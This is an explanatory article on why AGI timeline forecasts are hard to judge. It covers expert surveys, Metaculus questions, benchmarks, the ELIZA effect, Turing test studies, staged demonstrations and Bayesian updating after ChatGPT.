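# Why AGI timelines are hard to judge: what chatbot demonstrations and benchmark scores can and cannot show

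## What an AGI timeline is and what evidence it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could write a contract, debug software, plan a clinical trial and learn an unfamiliar job. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and some think it already exists, so a forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI exists today, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. Cybernews had described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original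 training. With so few respondents, the percentages are rough.

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over dates, with some probability left for "never", because nobody knows the year AGI will arrive. Forecasters usually report a few points on it. The median is the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the 10% and 90% points are the dates by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance. These points can be decades apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and their combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Writers can therefore cite the same forecast either to warn of 2027 or to reassure readers with 2047. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead of the median. Its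 own summary for the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that people who are optimistic about a field's potential may be more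 likely to work in it, which could also bias expert surveys.

Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone and score them for accuracy. The largest for AGI is Metaculus, where about 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of "general AI". In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander cites an analysis of Metaculus users' record on 1,373 shorter-term yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple base-rate formula in both groups, but by a smaller margin on AI (0.88 against 1.25 on the scoring scale). AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may just pick harder questions about it.

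Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Nobody has yet been able to check whether this skill extends to a technology that may be decades away.

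Model builders write their assumptions down as equations. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says the group's original model started from the time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Critics can dispute each assumption in a model like this, which is hard to do with a survey median. But the forecast is only as good as its inputs, which the modellers still choose by judgement.

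AGI has never arrived before, so none of these groups can estimate its timing from past cases. They reason from what present systems do and how fast those systems have improved. Alexander reasons this way in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts the chance of its arrival at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main argument is that AI already answers hard questions well enough, and that METR's graph and similar measures show its remaining weaknesses shrinking quickly. His later dates allow for an obstacle that those weaknesses now hide, such as an inability to keep learning on the job. He also separates the date when AI could do the work from the date when it does even half of it, and sees only a 50% chance that the gap will be shorter than ten years. Many public arguments about timelines don't distinguish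 between these dates.

### How much the wording decides

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers two questions about when human-level AI would arrive. The first was when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, at the end of a list of questions about particular occupations, was when all occupations would be fully automatable by the same standard. According to Alexander, the median answer was 2061 for every task and 2138 for all occupations.

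The gap persisted in the October 2023 survey, where the medians were 2047 and 2116, and in the answers from December 2024, where they were 2042 and 2098. The change of wording moved the median by 77 years at first, then by 69, then by 56. Even the smallest of these gaps is about three times as long as the time from the end of 2024 to 2042.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. On a plain reading, then, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents took "every task" to mean something narrower, or perhaps the list of occupations made them think of surgeons and plumbers when the abstract question had not. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Alexander suspects that many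 respondents, such as a computer vision specialist who may never have considered the question, had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. If he is right, neither median shows what AI researchers believe, and a headline that gives only 2042 reports only the more exciting of the two.

Smaller changes in how the question is asked matter as well. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes asking researchers either for the year in which an event reaches a fixed probability or for the probability of the event by a fixed year. Consistent forecasters would imply the same probabilities either way, but researchers in 2016 did not. They said 2020 when asked for the year with a 50% chance that AI could classify unfamiliar images, yet they also gave a 50% chance when asked about 2026.

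Definitions also change when other people repeat a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the gap of 69 years but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. It matches the definition in an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (work from the previous decade, reposted in 2025), whose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Something similar has happened to a forecast by a group who made predictions about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030, defined as AI that can do every task, "seemingly including robotics". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how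 AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 for what appears to be the same group, but its definition covers only cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as rewiring a house.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone narrower than AGI, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports the group's figures from the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a definition that is among the most demanding for non-physical work.

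| Forecast and source | What has to exist | Date of forecast | Median | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | April–May 2026, published June | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
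| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| "Weakly general AI", Metaculus | One system that passes a Turing test, a school exam, a language test and a video-game test | October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 25% by 23 September 2026, 75% by 1 November 2029 |
| "General AI", Metaculus | One system that passes a harder Turing test, expert questions, programming problems and an assembly task | October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 25% by 26 March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
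| AI Impacts survey, every task, in Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | |
| AI Impacts survey, all occupations, in Portfolio | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | December 2024, published September 2026 | 2098 | |
| AI Futures Project, in AI Productivity | The Automated Coder | Spring 2026 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 for co-forecaster Eli Lifland | Slightly earlier in the August 2026 update |

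The medians run from 2027 to 2098, and a reader cannot simply average them. The Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The forecast is also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. Critics objected to this kind of question in an earlier round, and the Institute changed the wording of its report in response, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

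Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) labels the outer dates for Metaculus as the 25% and 75% points, so only the middle half of the probability lies between them. For the weaker question, the 25% point had already passed by the time of the forecast. Presumably some users had not updated old predictions, or thought that an existing system would qualify if someone ran the tests.

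The forecasts of AI Impacts' researchers differed by 56 years between two definitions, while the Institute's experts and superforecasters, who were given the same definition, differed by three years. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest checking what a forecast is about before checking who made it.

### What the Metaculus questions contain

Metaculus needs questions that a judge can settle, so it replaces "matches people across most cognitive tasks" with two lists of tests. In Alexander's summary, the weaker list requires a system to pass the SAT (the American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. On the harder list, it has to build a Lego model, solve the kind of coding problems that employers set in job interviews, and match experts at answering questions from any field. Under either list, the system must also be able to explain its choices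 and pass a Turing test, in which human judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, gives some of the details. A single unified system must meet every requirement, so a combination of a separate chess engine, chatbot and robot arm would not qualify. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows text, images and audio, and the judges are told to try to expose the machine. The reference site Longterm Wiki names two of the other tests: MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

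A system could pass all these tests without being general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that cannot develop new abilities on its own but happens to have those on the list. Longterm Wiki adds that a system might pass and still be unable to work independently enough to replace an employee. Conversely, an AI that matched people in all intellectual work but could not control a robot's hands would fail the Lego test, and the question would stay open. The date of 8 November 2030 is a forecast of when a system will have passed these tests and the result will have been announced, and treating it as a forecast of AGI requires a further argument.

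### How a benchmark works

MMLU and APPS are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and each single task is an item. Here is an invented item of the ambiguous-sentence kind:

> The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide. What was too wide, the sofa or the door?

The answer is the sofa. Changing "wide" to "narrow" makes the answer the door, although the grammar is the same. A system that relies on grammar alone will get one version wrong. Test designers hope that answering both versions correctly requires some knowledge of sofas and doors.

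The usual score is the percentage of correct answers, which guessing can inflate. On questions with two options, blind guessing earns 50% on average. A model that knows half the answers and guesses at the rest can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Programming benchmarks leave less room for luck, because the testers run the model's code and check what it produces.

Researchers judge whether a score of 75% is good by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The result depends on which group they choose. If hurried volunteers score 92% and careful ones score 99%, a model that scores 95% is above human level by the first baseline but below it by the second.

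Finally, the items have to be new to the model. If the sofa sentence and its answer were on a web page in the training data, a correct reply may come only from memory. Benchmark makers therefore often withhold a set of items, called a held-out test set, from developers and training data, and publish only the scores.

### From an observation to a date

Suppose that a model answers 95% of such sentences correctly. From this observation, someone infers that the model can use everyday knowledge to interpret language. They then infer that a model with this and similar capabilities must be close to general intelligence, meaning that it nearly matches people across cognitive tasks. Finally, they estimate a date for AGI from how close the model seems to be and how fast earlier models improved.

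Predicting AGI from a demonstration involves the same steps. Someone who tries ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and comes away expecting AGI within five years has inferred a capability from a few good replies, then general intelligence from that capability, and then a date. Each step can go wrong in either direction. The model may have memorised the sentences, or a clumsy test format may have kept it from using an ability it has. It may interpret language well but plan badly, or match people in office work but fail a list of tests because it cannot assemble a Lego set. The pace of the past few years may also slow down or speed up before the predicted date.

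## Why people infer too much from a fluent chatbot

People who infer an AGI date from a demonstration first go from "it did this" to "it can do that". People took this step too quickly long before ChatGPT. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) explains that ELIZA relied on pattern matching and ready-made replies. It searched a sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and put the rest into a template. If someone typed "I am unhappy at work", it could reply "How long have you been unhappy at work?", although it contained no information about work or unhappiness. When nothing matched, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

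Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Researchers now use "the ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feelings because it writes like a person. According to *Who are you?* (2026), Weizenbaum himself objected when others treated ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test.

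Until recently only people could write fluent, relevant text, so such text was good evidence of a thinking author. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that this no longer holds, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, routinely produce such text. Unlike ELIZA, which relied on templates, today's chatbots can also write working software and solve mathematics problems. But a user has to establish those abilities by running the software or checking the proof, and the fluency of the reply adds little to that evidence.

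### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* describes how people mistakenly infer competence from performance. Performance is what a system did on one occasion, and competence is the wider ability that people would expect of a human who did the same. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without knowing any of that. A current chatbot would easily answer Brooks's Frisbee questions, but a reader still cannot tell from one good answer which other answers will be good.

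A few correct answers are often enough to show that a person understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and an examiner can catch the mistake with one or two questions. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if, of all the ways people interpret a concept, only the correct one gives the right answer to every question. A person who passes must therefore understand the concept. But a language model might interpret the concept in a way that no person does, and answer the keystone questions correctly but others wrongly. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian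 legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

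These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The study also assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it, but plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it. The difference between the models and people is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the raw figures. The formal argument does not depend on those figures, though, and it applies to any exam designed for people and given to a machine.

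*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) separates two kinds of language skill. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the situation and a sense of what other people intend. The two depend on different mechanisms in the human brain. For example, people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage, may have trouble forming sentences yet still solve logic puzzles or compose music. If thought can survive the loss of language, perhaps a machine can be fluent with much less thought behind it. Mahowald and colleagues judged that this was true of the models of the time, which had surprisingly good formal competence but "spotty" functional competence.

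The neuroscience only partly supports this. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different brain mechanisms without having developed separately, and that language may shape much of thought in ways that tests on aphasia patients do not detect. The verdict of "spotty" is also from early 2023, and models have since improved greatly at reasoning and mathematics. The distinction is still useful because good grammar is evidence of formal competence but provides little information about functional competence.

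### The first-step fallacy

A related mistake is to believe that AI research has been moving along a single line that ends in human-like intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards that end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had taken a step towards landing on the moon.

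*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that lead researchers to overconfident forecasts. The first is treating progress on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. One of Mitchell's historical examples is the US Navy's 1958 demonstration of the perceptron, an early neural network. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and reproduce itself. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s, after critical government reports in Britain and the United States. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were later described as first steps towards more general AI.

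Another fallacy Mitchell describes is that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that computers could play checkers at an adult level long before they could perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. A third fallacy is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. If a programmer names a piece of code UNDERSTAND, readers will assume that it understands something, so McDermott suggested naming it G0034 and then trying to show that it understands. Mitchell finds the same habit in claims that Watson could "read" medical texts. Her fourth fallacy, that intelligence is entirely in the brain, matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical work.

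Mitchell's own chapter is a warning to sceptics, however. In mid-2021 she listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half later. Dreyfus's argument shows that a forecast from a single success needs a further premise, that the same methods will keep working, but it does not show that this premise is false. A monkey at the top of a tree can climb no higher, whereas language models continued to improve as developers made them larger and trained them longer. Judging the premise requires evidence about the trend, which a single demonstration cannot provide.

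### How people generalise from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples in this way, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 of which came from MMLU.

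For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They reasonably treated a correct answer about a television comedy as irrelevant to arithmetic. They also reacted more to errors than to successes. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The researchers compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. Their score is higher when people trust right answers and distrust wrong ones, and a weight, α, sets how much the wrong ones matter. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when at least α/(1+α) confident that it is right. At α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At α = 99 the threshold is 99%, and GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, though the gap was small, since the best model scored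 only 0.392. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the others, but people who saw it succeed became too confident in its answers to the questions it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic, and its user soon learns to use it only for that. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve hard problems, starts using it for all mathematics, and ends up with more errors than the first user, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

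That user assumed that whoever can do a hard problem can do an easy one, a rule that works well for students. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested how far people apply this rule to machines. The researchers gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Predictions for ChatGPT fell as the problems became harder for humans, about half as steeply as predictions for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). ChatGPT's actual results barely changed between the problems people found easy and those they found hard.

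Experience did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 tasks one at a time to a person or an AI and saw each result. The AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard tasks, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its replies, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presentation also affects whether people think a model can, for instance, have intentions or remember things.

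The same habit can make people trust a good system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failures of a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as answering that question with a brand of baby food. After seeing the strange mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. A person who made such a strange mistake would probably not be worth consulting, and participants seem to have judged the chatbot the same way.

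*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) may have the result most relevant to AGI timelines. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it. Someone who thinks that way will take an excellent legal essay as a sign of general intelligence. All these experiments used systems that are now old, and newer models may have fewer odd gaps in their abilities, but the experiments measured a habit of users that better models do not remove.

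### What the Turing test results show

The Turing test would be a good measure of intelligence if fluent conversation were good evidence of it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party form of the test, in which a judge spent five minutes in text chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine 50% of the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the published version of the study, which adds a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

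| System | Persona prompt | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | |
| GPT-5 | Yes | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people it competed with. They also picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, about as often as GPT-4o, which can write essays and software. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* had already reported a similar result, with ELIZA succeeding 22% of the time and the best version of GPT-3.5 only 20%. A difference of two percentage points means little, but a measure of intelligence should place both GPT models far above ELIZA. Perhaps some judges mistook ELIZA's evasive replies for those of a bored human and recognized GPT-4o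 as a machine by its polished ones.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 36% of the time, and 73% of the time when the researchers' prompt told it whom to imitate. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a model could gain by hiding what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that raw brainpower is no longer the issue because AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people. On that reading, we can't infer AGI from GPT-4.5's 73% or low intelligence from GPT-4o's 21%.

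Whether AI has "passed the Turing test" depends on the length and medium of the conversation, and on how the tester prompted the machine. *Who are you?* describes a public game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and recognised the bot in 60% of the games where they met one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly identified human group discussions 61% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time.

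### Selected and staged displays

A company that publishes a demonstration can choose which attempt to show, whereas researchers running a Turing test count every conversation. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, so a company that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show, even though the system usually fails.

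The number of hidden attempts changes what a viewer should conclude from a demonstration. If a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to have a 20% or a 90% success rate, one success on a single attempt should raise the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If the company made ten attempts and showed only a success, the probability should rise only to 53%, because a system with either rate would very likely have succeeded at least once. Critics can also select examples. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will fail at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so a screenshot of one selected failure is also weak evidence.

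A selected success still proves that the system can do the task at least once. That may be enough where people can easily check the results. A mathematician with one correct proof can ignore nine bad ones, but errors matter to a patient whose doctor relies on the system.

Editing a demonstration can mislead viewers more than selecting which examples to show. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model Gemini seemed to watch a person draw a duck and play hand games, commenting aloud as it happened. Bloomberg then reported that Google had prompted the model with text and still images from the footage. According to Google's account of the method, the model was given pictures of all three rock, paper, scissors gestures and a hint that it was looking at a game. Google did disclose in a note with the video that it had reduced delays and shortened replies. The model could recognise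 the game from pictures and a hint, but viewers naturally inferred that it could follow live video and speech without help.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, gave a misleading description of what GPT-5 had done. He posted that it had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Searching an obscure literature is useful, and GPT-5 evidently did it well, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

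AI systems solved open mathematical problems soon after the episode. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, more or less on their own, with no earlier solution known, and AI systems solved further open problems during the year. Anyone who had taken the episode as proof that AI could not do new mathematics was therefore wrong. When a demonstration turns out to be misleading, a forecaster should return to the estimate they held before seeing it, but the misleading demonstration is no reason to go below that estimate.

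### Reliability over many steps

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a demonstration usually shows only a few. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete about 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will complete about 82%. Someone watching a short demonstration could hardly tell the system that fails most of these tasks from the one that completes most of them.

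The calculation is too pessimistic about systems that check their own work. If a system with a 5% error rate corrects four out of five mistakes, its effective error rate is 1%, and it also completes 82% of the tasks. Small gains in accuracy can also make progress look sudden. A system that gets 95% of steps right completes half of its tasks when they are about 14 steps long. At 99%, it completes half when they are about 69 steps long. This improvement of four percentage points, which few users would notice in a chat, makes the tasks it can complete half the time about five times as long. Dismissing a system because it cannot finish long tasks may therefore be as mistaken as overrating it because it did well on a short one.

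### What open access changes

Unlike the Gemini video, ChatGPT was open for anyone to try. Within months of its release in November 2022, millions of people had asked it questions that OpenAI had not chosen, and they found and published its mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux mention the best-known one, its failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A company cannot hide a failure rate of 80% from millions of users, so a chatbot's public success is much better evidence than a staged clip.

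When a chatbot is open to the public, the company no longer selects which replies people see, but users still do, because they share the most brilliant and the most foolish replies and rarely the ordinary ones. Practice does not necessarily correct wrong generalisations either. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a third of the participants who dealt with the humanlike AI still chose it for everything after 60 rounds of feedback. Most people also try a chatbot on short questions, which reveal little about tasks of 20 steps or more. Users can better judge how good a chatbot is at a particular job by writing down twenty typical tasks before starting and then counting every result.

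## How far forecasts moved after ChatGPT and other releases, and how far they should have

After carefully counting a chatbot's successes and failures, a forecaster still has to decide how much to change a forecast for AGI. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives the method. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were far off. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds that AGI is near by this ratio gives the new odds. The calculation does not include how impressive the evidence is.

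Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a company then releases a chatbot that writes good essays. Ana thinks such a chatbot had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI is less than ten years away and a 60% chance if it is further off. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 4 and her forecast rises to 27%. Ben also starts at 20% and agrees with the 90% figure, but he thinks the chatbot had only a 10% chance of appearing by now if AGI is further off. His ratio is 9, so his odds become 9 to 4 and his forecast rises to 69%.

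Ana and Ben disagree only about how likely good chatbots are in a world where AGI is still a long way off, and trying the chatbot will not settle that. Anyone who expects AI methods to achieve a great deal and then stall, as Dreyfus did, will choose a probability like Ana's. Someone who thinks only a nearly general intelligence could write a good essay will choose one like Ben's.

Ana's numbers imply a 66% chance that such a chatbot appears (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6). If it doesn't, her forecast should fall to about 6%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts of 27% and 6% average 20%, which is where she started. So a forecaster who is confident that next year's models will bring AGI closer should raise the forecast now, and one who raises it after every good release has to lower it when an expected good release fails to appear.

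### How much of ChatGPT was news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it had finished training the underlying language model early that year, and developers had been using closely related models for months. A forecaster who had tried those models already knew most of what ChatGPT could do, so the release should have changed their forecast very little. A forecaster who knew only GPT-3, released in 2020, and earlier models had two years of progress to take in at once. A large revision in December 2022 therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster overreacted, since they may have been catching up.

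In a comment on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a reader defends people who were late to take AI progress seriously. The reader argues that before the public could use these models, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that people could tell GPT-4 from a disappointment such as IBM's Watson only by using it. This is a fair point, because a company is almost as likely to have impressive examples to show when its system is weak as when it is capable.

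ChatGPT's popularity also gave companies a reason to spend far more on AI. Forecasters had badly underestimated this spending. In a tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT's release, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Anyone who thought AGI depended mainly on spending had good reason to forecast an earlier date, even if they had learned nothing about what chatbots could do.

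### The Metaculus record

Metaculus users have revised their AGI forecasts in public since 2020. According to Alexander, the median forecast on the easier of two questions, about "weakly general AI", started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again and then dropped steeply around April 2022. He thinks neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it much. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written after GPT-4's release in March 2023, seems to conflict with his account, since it reports that the forecast for the harder question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year.

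The two accounts are consistent, given where the forecasts stood just before ChatGPT. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians for 31 October 2022 as 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, recorded the easier question's drop on 12 April 2022. Some dates in the table are approximate.

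| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 | | Comment under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Comment under Leong |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | | Metaculus |
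| February 2025 or earlier | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in 2022 and 2023 came before ChatGPT. The easier question's date moved earlier by more than 14 years between spring and October 2022 and by only about two more by the following spring, so Alexander is right about that question. The harder question's date moved earlier by about 17 years before ChatGPT's release and by another nine after it, which is a substantial change. But the remaining wait roughly halved on both questions between October 2022 and spring 2023, from about 18 years to eight and a half on the harder one and from between five and six years to less than three on the easier one.

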